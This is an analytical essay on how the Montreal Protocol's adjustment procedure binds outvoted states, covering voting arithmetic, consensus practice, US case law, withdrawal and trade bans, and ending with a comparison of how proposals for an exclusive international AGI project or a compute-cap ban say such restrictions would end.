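Suppose 105 Article 5 parties and 45 non-Article 5 parties vote on an adjustment. The proposal needs 100 of the 150 votes, including at least 53 from Article 5 parties and 23 from the others.

| Yes votes from 105 Article 5 parties | Yes votes from 45 other parties | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 22 | 127 | Fails, one short of a majority among the 45 |
| 53 | 45 | 98 | Fails, two short of 100 |
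| 55 | 45 | 100 | Passes |
| 77 | 23 | 100 | Passes |

Non-Article 5 parties can defeat the proposal with 23 votes against, about 15 per cent of the total, while Article 5 parties need 51 to block it by themselves. The separate requirement for a majority of Article 5 parties has no effect, because even if all 45 other parties vote yes, the proposal needs 55 Article 5 votes to reach the required 100, more than the 53 that make a majority.

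The Article 5 majority is redundant in this way whenever Article 5 voters outnumber the rest by more than two to one. If every party voted today, the ratio would be almost three to one. Just before the London meeting in 1990, however, only 58 states and the European Community had joined. If 57 states had voted, 24 of them developing countries, a proposal would have needed 38 votes. The 33 developed countries could have reached that with the support of only five developing countries, whereas the London Amendment would have required 13.

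The requirement for separate majorities protected developing countries in 1990, but it now mostly protects developed countries. Developing countries (the Article 5 parties) have about three quarters of the votes, so without this requirement they could pass an adjustment that every developed country opposed.

The formula protects both groups more evenly when they are the same size. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee also uses it, with seven members from each group. A decision there needs ten of the 14 votes, including at least four from each group. All seven members of one group therefore cannot pass a decision with only three votes from the other, even though that makes ten.

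### Abstentions and the EU's votes

A government can withhold its support without blocking a proposal, because an abstention does not count as a vote. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft rules of procedure for meetings of the parties* (1989), "present and voting" covers only parties that vote yes or no, and the parties have kept this principle. If 95 of the 150 parties vote yes and 55 vote no, the proposal falls five votes short of two-thirds. If 15 of the opponents abstain instead, only 135 votes count, the threshold drops to 90, and the proposal passes, provided it has a majority in each group.

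Abstentions can also make the Article 5 majority matter again. If 30 of the 105 Article 5 parties abstain, the proposal needs 80 of the remaining 120 votes for a two-thirds majority. The 45 other parties and 35 Article 5 parties could supply those votes, but the proposal would still fail because a majority of the 75 Article 5 parties still voting is 38.

The European Union is a party alongside its 27 member states. On matters within its powers, it can cast 27 votes on their behalf, but only if they do not vote themselves. Those votes are a majority of the non-Article 5 group, which has about 50 votes if every party takes part. The rules imply, but do not state, that the EU's votes count towards the group majority as they do towards the total. If so, the EU can block any adjustment alone, and it can also supply the whole majority required from developed countries. An adjustment the EU supported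 could then pass even if the United States, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom all voted no, unless enough Article 5 parties joined them to bring the opposition above a third of the total.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules applicable to the election of the officers*, at least 132 of the 198 parties must be present for a meeting to take decisions. The 1989 draft rules provide for voting by show of hands, but any party can ask for a roll call or a secret ballot. They would also have suspended the voting rights of any party more than two years behind on its contributions, but the numbering of the later rules suggests that the parties dropped this provision.

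The parties may vote on an adjustment only after exhausting "all efforts at consensus", but Article 2(9) does not specify who decides whether they have. Presumably the president of the meeting would rule on it. Under the 1989 draft, a simple majority could immediately overturn that ruling.

### A vote nobody has called

As far as the public record shows, the parties have never voted on an adjustment. The direct evidence comes from accounts of the meetings in London in 1990, Vienna in 1995 and Montreal in 2007, which describe adoption by consensus. Gehring also noted in the treaty's early years that virtually all substantive decisions were made by consensus.

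A dispute in July 2026 suggests that the later meetings did not vote on adjustments. A contested committee seat nearly went to a ballot, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) described the vote that delegates had avoided as "unprecedented". The description concerned committee membership, not adjustments, but governments that had already voted on binding cuts would hardly have found a committee election so new and alarming.

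Consensus requires less than agreement, because a government can join it and state its reservations afterwards. At Vienna in 1995, for example, Iran joined the consensus on the delegates' credentials and then declared that this did not mean it recognised Israel. Under the European treaty on air pollution, governments adopted a 1985 protocol on sulphur emissions by consensus, though some did not sign it. Governments cannot avoid an adjustment in this way, because it binds the parties that kept quiet as well as those that supported it.

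The procedural rules give a government that is unsure it has the votes for its proposal good reason to avoid a vote. Under the 1989 draft, a meeting that has rejected a proposal can reconsider it only if two thirds of those voting agree. But an item that the meeting doesn't finish goes onto the next year's agenda automatically.

Consensus also makes a decision harder to challenge. In 1989 the parties set the missing ozone-depleting potential of halon-2402 by a simple decision rather than an adjustment or amendment. In 1990 they created the interim fund, although neither the Vienna Convention nor the Protocol contained a specific legal basis for it. Gehring argues that nobody contests such decisions on formal grounds because the negotiations make the participating states willing to accept them. A donor that had lost a vote on the fund would have had a motive to contest it and a respectable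 legal argument.

### Whether the possibility of a vote softens resistance

The possibility of a vote might influence negotiations even if nobody calls one. A delegation that expects to lose has a reason to trade its objection for a concession while the others still want its agreement. The contrary view is that governments have learned from three and a half decades without a vote that other governments will not outvote them, so a determined opponent can refuse to compromise.

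The absence of votes fits both views, so the evidence has to come from how particular disputes ended. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes the same puzzle in enforcement, where an unused procedure may be useless or may deter so well that nobody needs it.

At Vienna in 1995, governments gave up positions they had defended in the debate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995) records that many delegates opposed any controls on HCFCs and methyl bromide in developing countries, and that one thought it too early to set any end date for methyl bromide. Yet the parties agreed by consensus to phase out methyl bromide in developed countries and HCFCs in developing ones.

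However, the compromise favored the reluctant governments. Delegates had two options for HCFCs in developed countries: lower the percentage in the formula for the cap from 3.1 to 2.1 and end consumption in 2015, or keep 3.1 and end consumption in 2030. They settled on 2.8 and 2030, much closer to no change. A large majority ready to force a vote would probably have secured a result nearer the middle or beyond it. The parties also acknowledged that new controls on developing countries would require additional funding, so the prospect of a vote was at most one of several reasons to give way.

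The disputed seat on the Implementation Committee, a ten-member body that examines cases of non-compliance, is perhaps better evidence that a vote can matter. In November 2025 the parties could not agree on a nominee from the Eastern European states, and the dispute kept the meeting going until late at night, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The committee could not meet in the meantime, and the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok in July 2026 to fill the seat, which they did without a ballot.

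The timing suggests that an approaching vote helped to end the deadlock. But in elections, the rules prescribe a secret ballot when there are more candidates than seats or when somebody objects to a candidate, so nobody has to take the unpopular step of demanding one. With an adjustment, somebody would have to declare that the search for consensus had failed.

### Russia in 1995

In 1995 Russia was about to miss the January 1996 deadline for developed countries to end their CFC consumption. It was in an economic crisis, and the Multilateral Fund pays only for developing countries. Russia wanted the Meeting of the Parties to give it and four other former communist countries (Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine) five extra years. The request went instead to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as the five governments reporting that they would probably violate the protocol.

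The committee can only make recommendations, but the parties had never substantially departed from them. The committee drafted a separate decision for Russia, with a commitment to a phase-out, regular monitoring and limits on exports. Belarus and Ukraine accepted similar export limits, which affected them little because they made no ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia was the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union, and it planned to earn foreign currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad.

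Russia objected to the paragraphs on monitoring and trade. At the Vienna meeting, its delegate said banning exports of recycled halons ran counter to "economic, technological and environmental wisdom" and proposed leaving the open questions to an expert group for at least another six months. The other parties refused to wait and adopted the decision at that meeting.

What Russia did when the parties adopted the decision is less clear. The Ozone Secretariat records that the parties adopted all the draft decisions by consensus. Victor writes that they adopted this one "by consensus" (the quotation marks are his) with Russia dissenting. Russia may have stated its disagreement without formally objecting, or the president may have passed over an objection. Either way, Russia opposed the decision but could not stop it, and the parties did not vote.

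So one determined government does not always have a veto, though Russia did not lose completely. Some developing countries wanted a tighter ban on its exports, and their revisions made the text more ambiguous than the committee's draft. The final version barred Russia from exporting through other former Soviet states, such as Belarus and Ukraine, but did not explicitly forbid direct sales to developing countries.

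Russia probably had bigger worries than a vote. It needed money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the Protocol, which would not approve further projects until the committee and the parties had accepted Russia's plan. Other governments could also refuse to import Russian chemicals, and Victor suggests that those import controls might matter more than anything Russia did at its own border. The decision left the CFC deadline unchanged because it was not an adjustment. The parties were willing to go this far against an isolated country that wanted money from them, but imposing a new cut on a country that needed nothing would have gone further.

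### The undecided items of November 2026

The parties adopted 22 decisions in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but could not agree on two subjects. One was the plan for more atmospheric monitoring stations, which failed because the parties disagreed about the terms for host countries.

The other subject was a set of proposals to strengthen the treaty's institutions by improving import and export licensing, data reporting and the fight against illegal trade. The parties had already postponed this item in November 2025, as IISD reported. A year later they could not agree even on optional additional tools, and they will return to the item in 2027.

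Neither subject required an adjustment. Under the rules of procedure, a decision on either would normally have needed only two thirds of the votes, without separate majorities in the two groups, so a vote would have been easier to win than one on a new cut. The parties habitually seek consensus first on ordinary decisions, though the draft rules do not require it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that governments will not outvote one another, because nobody has published a count of who supported the proposals. Their sponsors may have lacked two thirds of the votes. Other governments may have shared the doubts about monitoring that India, Saudi Arabia and Iran had expressed in July. A vote can also be useless when carrying out the decision depends on the governments that lost, since a majority cannot run a station in a country that does not want one. That only partly explains the outcome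 for the monitoring plan, because three governments had shown interest in hosting stations. It explains even less about the voluntary tools, since a government that lost a vote on them could have carried on as before.

The threat of a vote seems to have some force against a government that stands alone, but very little against several governments acting together. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so the threat is believable only once the opposition is small. Even then, the parties have so far preferred to soften the text, offer money or wait another year.

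Postponing a decision sometimes leads to agreement. The parties also postponed the reorganisation of TEAP in 2025, and they agreed on it in 2026. They may eventually agree on monitoring too, but a deadlock there favours the opponents because it leaves the gaps in the network unfilled, which suits any government that does not want its neighbours to measure its emissions. Under Article 2(4), by contrast, a deadlock would have cut CFC consumption in half.

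## How a decision binds a state that opposed it

The parties have apparently never voted on an adjustment, so no government has been bound by one it voted against. The law is fairly clear that such a government would have the same new limit as everyone else. It could meet the limit, break it or leave the treaty.

### From adoption to obligation

After the meeting, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies every party, and this notice starts the six-month wait. The Secretary-General cannot review an adjustment or hold it back. The adjustment binds governments even if they do not sign, ratify or acknowledge it, and a letter of protest would have no legal effect.

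An objector cannot fall back on the old limit, because the new one replaces it for every member state. The United Nations handbook published after the 1992 Copenhagen meeting prints the new limits in place of the 1987 ones. States that join later must accept the limits in force when they join. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also forbids reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exempt itself from part of it.

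The first new limit may apply years after an adjustment enters into force, or within months. The 2007 HCFC adjustments became binding in 2008 but imposed no new limits until 2010. Just over three months after the Copenhagen adjustments became binding, developed countries had to have cut their CFC use to 75 per cent below 1986 levels and stopped all but essential uses of halons. Their industries had known these dates since the Copenhagen meeting, about 13 months before the limits applied.

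### Treaties that let a state object

Most environmental treaties let an outvoted state exempt itself from a decision. Under the whaling convention of 1946, three quarters of the members voting can change the hunting rules, but a change does not bind a government that objects in time. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, a party has 90 days after a vote to enter a reservation on a newly listed species, and other parties then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species.

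Some lawyers call a power "legislative" if a majority can bind a minority without letting it opt out, and "quasi-legislative" if the minority can object (Churchill and Ulfstein 2000, *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). By these definitions, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have a legislative power, while the parties to the whaling convention and CITES have a quasi-legislative one.

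Opting out keeps reluctant states inside a treaty, but over time its members end up with different obligations. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, give the example of the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, which began with 12 chemicals and to which its parties later added 20. Of those 20, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11.

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental agreements and found 491 procedures for amending them. Only 30 of these give a single state neither a veto nor an opt-out. Under 14 of the 30, a state that does not accept a change has to leave the treaty. Under the other 16, the change would bind that state unless it withdrew. Most of the 16 concern narrow or minor matters, and states had never used the few that allow major changes.

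Scott (2018), in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, calls the ozone procedure unique among environmental treaties. A few similar procedures exist on paper, but this seems to be the only one that governments have used repeatedly to impose large new obligations.

Governments cannot easily improvise such a power later. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste tried to ban exports from rich to poor countries by a simple decision. Scott reports that some of them doubted a decision could change their treaty obligations, so a year later the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment, which needed ratifications and entered into force only in 2019.

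### Consent given in advance

The usual legal justification for adjustments is that every party agreed to them when it ratified Article 2(9). Scott argues that consent is therefore "largely preserved even if only at the point of ratification". Similarly, a member of a housing cooperative who votes against a new roof still has to help pay for it, because they accepted the voting rules when they joined.

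This kind of consent is rather weak. When a government ratified the original Protocol in 1989, its parliament had approved only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and the next year the parties changed the cut to a complete phase-out. A government may also inherit the procedure from predecessors who left office decades ago. A delegation of two people cannot attend five negotiating groups at once, and Bélanger and Morin mention a particular worry that states with few diplomats could acquire obligations they had little influence on.

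One reply is that requiring consent causes trouble when everyone shares the benefit. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) describes a group of international lawyers who take this view, including Andrew Guzman, who called the commitment to consent "a major problem for today's international legal system". The ozone layer protects people in every country, whether or not their government helped to preserve it, so each government is tempted to let others bear the cost. If every state had to agree, the most reluctant one could hold back the rest.

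Krisch has some sympathy with this argument but considers it one-sided because it leaves out the question of who ought to decide. That question is easy to answer when the decision is whether to keep using CFCs. A tonne released in one country thins the ozone above others, so the decision is never purely national. The answer is less obvious for the timetable, because the costs of a rapid phase-out fall mostly on the country that has to make it.

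Krisch also cites an early position of the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who held that good results justify binding decisions only if nobody ends up worse off. Adjustments come closer to this standard than most international rules, because the Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' agreed extra costs. They do not fully meet it, because developed countries get no compensation and developing countries have often disputed whether the money was enough.

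Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope defend international rules on different grounds in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010). They argue that a rule's authority depends less on formal consent than on how governments make and apply it. The rule should be public, clear, consistent and possible to obey, and officials should follow it in practice. Adjustments do well by these tests because the limits are precise numbers, governments have months or years to prepare, and the panels advise on what is feasible. The 2007 percentages do less well because a closed group settled them on the last evening, though the full meeting still had to adopt them.

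The advance-consent argument is therefore good enough for changes to dates and percentages, which any government reading Article 2(9) could expect. It is weaker for decisions that the state was less able to foresee when it joined.

### What the court decided in *NRDC v. EPA*

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a methyl bromide case decided by the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit, concerned an ordinary decision of the parties, not an adjustment. Some commentators mistakenly cite it as a ruling on whether adjustments are law in the United States.

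EPA's rule for 2005 allowed all the new methyl bromide that the parties had approved. NRDC argued that the rule broke the parties' conditions because EPA had not subtracted existing stocks from the new supply, had let users without an exemption draw on those stocks, and had not rechecked whether the total was the smallest feasible amount.

NRDC first had to show that the rule could harm its members. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The court at first dismissed the case because it thought the yearly risk to NRDC's members was trivial. It changed its mind after EPA's own expert said lifetime risk was the better measure. By the estimates before the court, a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, or two to four cases among NRDC's nearly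 half a million members.

NRDC then lost on the main question. The Clean Air Act, which implements the Protocol in American law, allows methyl bromide exemptions only to the extent "consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that EPA therefore had to follow the parties' decisions about exemptions. The court replied that these decisions were not part of the Protocol, which only provides that the parties will agree on exemptions later, an arrangement the court called an "agreement to agree". It gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, which nobody would think had changed American law.

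The judges also wanted to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were enforceable law, Congress might have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. The court found it more plausible to read the Protocol and the Clean Air Act as creating an "international political commitment". It held only that the exemption decisions are not "law" under the Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress how limited this holding was.

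Adjustments came up only in passing. NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The court noted that Congress had defined the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". If anything, this definition gives adjustments a stronger legal basis than the decisions NRDC tried to enforce.

Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the American delegation when the parties negotiated the exemptions, criticised the court's reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He argued that the court had overlooked the obvious possibility that a decision can bind the United States internationally even if American courts cannot enforce it. The court had also relied on the other parties' failure to start non-compliance proceedings against the United States, but Hollis pointed out that they may have thought EPA was complying.

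John Knox, another lawyer, asked in a comment on the post what the ruling would mean for adjustments. The Protocol expressly makes adjustments binding, so a court could hardly call them political commitments. But if they are more than that, they raise the constitutional problem the judges had avoided.

### From an adjustment to a national rule

An adjustment binds governments but not chemical companies, which obey national law. In the United States, section 606 of the Clean Air Act says EPA must issue a stricter schedule whenever a change to the Protocol requires faster cuts than the Act does. EPA must first publish a proposal and take public comments. Anyone can petition EPA to act, and it has 180 days to grant or refuse the petition. If it grants one, it must issue the final rule within a year.

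EPA used this power after the Copenhagen meeting. The Act gave CFC producers until 2000, and in December 1993 EPA moved the date to 1996 to match the parties' decision. Under another section of the Act, the stricter provision governs where the Act and the Protocol conflict.

This arrangement largely answers the constitutional worry. A company that ignores the new limit breaks an EPA rule, which rests on an act of Congress, and a court can enforce the rule without treating the parties' decision as American law. If EPA refused to issue any rule, opponents of that refusal could probably sue under section 606. The judges might then have to decide the question they avoided in 2006.

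Congress can also prevent later adjustments from changing domestic law. For methyl bromide, the U.S. Code requires EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998" and to be no stricter. If the parties had later chosen an earlier end date, the United States would have been bound internationally, but EPA might have lacked the authority to carry out the obligation. A separate 2020 law sets its own schedule for HFCs.

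The *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, 2023) reproduce the Montreal Protocol, including its paragraph on adjustments, as a schedule to an act. When the parties adopt new limits, someone has to update the schedule. Saint Lucia would be bound by the new limits even if the schedule were out of date, because under the general law of treaties a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse not performing a treaty.

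Complying with a lower limit can be simpler than the law behind it. Article 4B requires every party to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, so a country that makes none of them can comply by licensing smaller imports, provided its customs officers can stop smuggling.

### Leaving the treaty

A government that will not accept an adjustment can withdraw. Under Article 19, it may give written notice four years or more after it first had to limit its CFCs, and it remains a party for a year after that notice.

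In the early rounds, an outvoted government could not withdraw in time to avoid being bound. The Protocol took effect in 1989, and the four-year wait and the year's notice meant that no government could leave before 1994. The London adjustments became binding in 1991 and the Copenhagen adjustments in September 1993.

Leaving the Protocol is fairly easy today. Suppose a long-standing party had opposed the Vienna adjustments and given notice of withdrawal on 8 December 1995, the day after the meeting adopted them. The adjustments would have bound it for only four months, from 5 August 1996 until its withdrawal took effect that December. A limit that started a few years later would never have applied to it.

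A state cannot escape a limit by leaving the Montreal Protocol and rejoining, because the treaty allows no reservations and a returning state would have to accept every limit then in force. Iceland, by contrast, left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium on commercial whaling.

Bélanger and Morin argue that procedures without an opt-out build a threat of withdrawal into the negotiations, and that powerful states benefit most because others would feel their departure more. The American warning about a "fragile coalition" during the methyl bromide dispute worked somewhat like such a threat, although no adjustment was at stake. The other parties would have less reason to give way to a small state that threatened to leave.

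No party has ever left the Protocol. Article 19 does not make leaving slow or difficult, so parties must have stayed because of what they would lose by leaving.

### What a departing state would lose

A state that left would lose legal access to imported supplies. Article 4 requires parties to ban trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties. For the original CFCs and halons, the import ban began in 1990 and the export ban in 1993, and the parties later extended both bans to other chemicals. Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making these chemicals and refuse new subsidies for such exports.

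The rules also cover some finished goods. In 1991 the parties listed products containing CFCs or halons, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers, and agreed to stop importing them from non-parties. A country that exported such products therefore had a reason to join even if it did not care about ozone.

These restrictions work better the more states have joined. In 1990 a country outside the treaty could still trade with India and China. Now every state is a party, so one that left would have no lawful foreign source of the chemicals. The parties could exempt it from the trade ban only if they found it was fully complying with the limits. A state that left to escape an adjustment could not meet that condition.

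For the chemicals still in use, however, the threat is weaker than it once was. Article 4 bans trade in HCFCs and HFCs with non-parties, but does not provide for a ban on products that contain them. A country that made its own HFCs could leave the Protocol and keep exporting air conditioners filled with them, unless individual importing countries objected. Its home market would be unaffected. But a small country that imports all its refrigerant would be in serious trouble within a year or two.

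A departing developing country would also lose its claim on the Multilateral Fund. This could matter more than trade to a government that is still converting its factories. Developed countries pay into the fund, so leaving would save them money.

### Staying in and missing the limit

A government could also remain a party and fail to make the required cut. Under general treaty law, a state injured by a serious breach usually responds by suspending its own obligations towards the offender. This makes little sense for the ozone layer, as the other parties would only harm themselves by using more CFCs in return. Scott explains that more than twenty environmental treaties have developed, or are developing, non-compliance procedures, which are usually meant to help a state comply before other parties consider punishing it.

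The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure can start when another party complains, the Secretariat raises a problem it finds in the reported data, or a state reports itself. Scott notes that the Protocol was the first environmental agreement to allow self-reporting and that governments used this option fairly often in the 1990s. The Implementation Committee then asks the state for an explanation and usually works out a plan with dates. The Meeting of the Parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, such as trading rights or access to funding.

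A state cannot defend itself in the non-compliance procedure by saying that it opposed the adjustment. But under Article 5, a developing country can notify the Secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the promised funding or technology has not arrived. The parties must consider the notification at their next meeting, and until then nobody may use the procedure against that country.

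The procedure suits a government that wants to comply but is having difficulty. It worked with Russia because Russia needed outside funding and buyers for its chemicals. A rich state that openly refused would need neither help nor money. The other parties could suspend its rights, but suspending its right to trade would come close to treating it as a non-party, and they might prefer to keep it involved.

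### How much the law does by itself

States have been slow to ratify the HFC amendment, whereas the 2007 HCFC adjustments needed no ratification, which suggests that legal form matters by itself. Some of the delay comes from weaker incentives, since the ban on trading HFCs with states outside the amendment has not started yet. But a government that was unenthusiastic or merely slow could stay outside the HFC limits by not ratifying them, while avoiding the HCFC limits would have required a drastic step such as leaving the Protocol.

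So the law determines who has an obligation, and a state cannot legally stay in the treaty and ignore a decision it opposed. The law does less to make governments comply. Companies in China made CFC-11 years after it had become illegal, and the binding duty to destroy HFC-23 has not closed the gap between reported and measured emissions.

The incentives would probably be enough to make most parties comply even if the legal duty were weaker. A country that imports its refrigerants and receives money from the fund has little to gain from defiance. The real test of Article 2(9) would be an adjustment adopted over the objection of a large country with its own chemical industry and home market. Such a country could bear the losses from leaving, so its compliance would depend more on national law, its reputation and whether it still wanted the treaty to succeed.

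## What a decision to end AI exclusivity would have to establish

Governments that adjust the Montreal Protocol choose a new percentage, date or exception for a chemical already on the list, so they know what they are deciding. To end an exclusive AI project, governments would first have to agree on what ending it meant. The published proposals would not help them much, because most explain in detail how the restrictions would begin but say very little about how they would end.

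### Two designs for an exclusive project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of an international AI monopoly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

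MAGIC would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. It would then try to build models that were equally capable but provably safe, and only then move slowly to stronger ones. If it could not prove its models safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

This is a rule for pausing the project's own work. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say under what conditions anyone else could start again, or who would decide. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent only for the original agreement to restrict something dangerous. Their example is the switch from CFCs to HFCs, which the parties had already needed to revisit in 2016.

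The second design comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by the research group Forethought, which describes the paper as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The United States and eight allies would found a company-like organisation, sell shares in it, and agree to stop training the most advanced models elsewhere. As an exception, a member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

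Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly" and calls its draft treaty an interim arrangement. Members would have to replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If they could not tell whether AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. The committee's finding could start the five-year period, but it would have no say in what followed. The draft does not require the replacement to be any less exclusive, and it has no rule for what happens if members fail to agree on one in time.

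The members could loosen the monopoly earlier by amending the treaty, publishing a model or passing the project's intellectual property to companies. Each step would need two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block any of them. The draft sets no conditions for taking these steps.

### Treaty drafts that restrict everyone

Other proposals start with a ban on dangerous development and leave a joint project for later, if they include one at all. The earliest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the clearest end condition in any of these texts. It would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. A future international agency could lift this threshold if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance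 in most or all domains).

The draft only commits states to negotiate in good faith to create the agency. The agency would do research on powerful AI, enforce the treaty and judge whether its own research had succeeded. A separate paragraph of the draft bans human-level AI, and the agency has no express power to lift that ban, so raising the threshold might leave the more important prohibition in force. The preamble sets a broader test than the article on the agency. It requires the "international community" to be confident both that people can control such systems and that the necessary governance is in place.

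Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their draft agreement uses the same limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Forethought's. It also restricts research on better training methods and has no end date.

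The conditions for lifting these restrictions appear only as suggestions in the discussion around the draft. They include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of success, and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They also include strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". Nobody would certify that these conditions had been met. A technical body could propose changes to the limits, but China and the United States could each veto them, and amending the treaty would require both countries to agree.

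Under the last condition on that list, a joint project would come at the end of the ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that everyone outside the project would remain restricted. Exclusivity would then be a second stage, after the ban, and would need its own end condition.

Of these authors, only Finke writes mainly about exit. He compared eight international agreements, including the ozone treaties, and found that none gives criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly deal with withdrawal by a single state. The AI proposals' lack of such criteria is therefore normal for treaties. But it matters more here, because a permanent ban on chemical weapons would deprive its members of little, while a permanent AI monopoly could deny them large benefits.

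Finke separates a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He grades several types of condition. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not show whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's defences is the only type he rates highly for accuracy, but it is harder to verify. He therefore recommends that governments restrict AI for five years and use that time to set up an organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.

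Any proposal from the organisation would need the parties' agreement. If they could not agree, they might extend the restrictions for two years or end them. Finke does not say what would happen if they could not agree on either option, but he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so the limits would presumably lapse. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the same deadlock would keep the ban in force indefinitely.

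### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban sets two conditions for lifting it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, asks governments to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and stay in control, and "strong public buy-in."

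The first signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The Statement has since received 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, according to its website.

The two conditions resemble a two-key procedure because both experts and the public would have to be satisfied. But the Statement names no body to judge whether either condition is met. Under the ozone treaty, governments appoint the panels, so it is clear whose agreement counts. "Broad scientific consensus" leaves open whether scientists who work for AI companies count, and how many dissenters are too many. "Public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in all of them. Public buy-in also differs from a vote of governments at an international meeting,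 because a government can vote for something most of its citizens oppose.

The Statement makes its conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Even if scientists and the public were both satisfied, governments could keep the ban without contradicting anything the signatories asked for. This is reasonable in a short public appeal, but a treaty with the same wording would never entitle outsiders to have the ban lifted, whatever the evidence.

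Scher and colleagues present their draft as one form this prohibition could take. Their suggested conditions keep the requirement for scientific consensus but leave out public support, and two governments would make the decision.

### Four ways to end exclusivity

Governments could end the project and keep the ban on everyone else, or lift the ban and keep the project, so "ending exclusivity" could refer to at least four different decisions.

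The mildest option is to license other developers. The ban would stay, but a company or country could train advanced models if it accepted inspections and security rules. Forethought's exception for approved training runs is a limited form of licensing. Scher and colleagues would also let their technical body authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Governments can withdraw a licence from a developer that breaks the rules, although they cannot take back what its staff have learned.

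Governments could instead release much of what the project has made while keeping the ban, because people can use a model they are not allowed to build. The project could sell access to a model that runs on its own computers, give its designs to selected companies, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing the weights is practically irreversible. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using models companies have already published, so their draft only tries to prevent large modifications.

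The project's safety methods may also be dangerous to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways to get the same performance from smaller models, because smaller models would be easier to understand. An outsider who applied such a method to the largest models could make them much more powerful. Publishing the methods could therefore help rivals more than releasing a finished model would, even though a government might consider the methods the harmless part of a release.

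The third decision is to lift the ban, either at once or by raising the computing limit in steps, as Finke envisages. If the body in charge failed to act, the ban could also become meaningless without anyone having decided to end it. Unlike a limit on tonnes of CFCs, a computing limit gets looser every year as researchers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what today takes 243 times as many. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, and it is why MAGIC and Miotti's treaty would both lower their limits over time.

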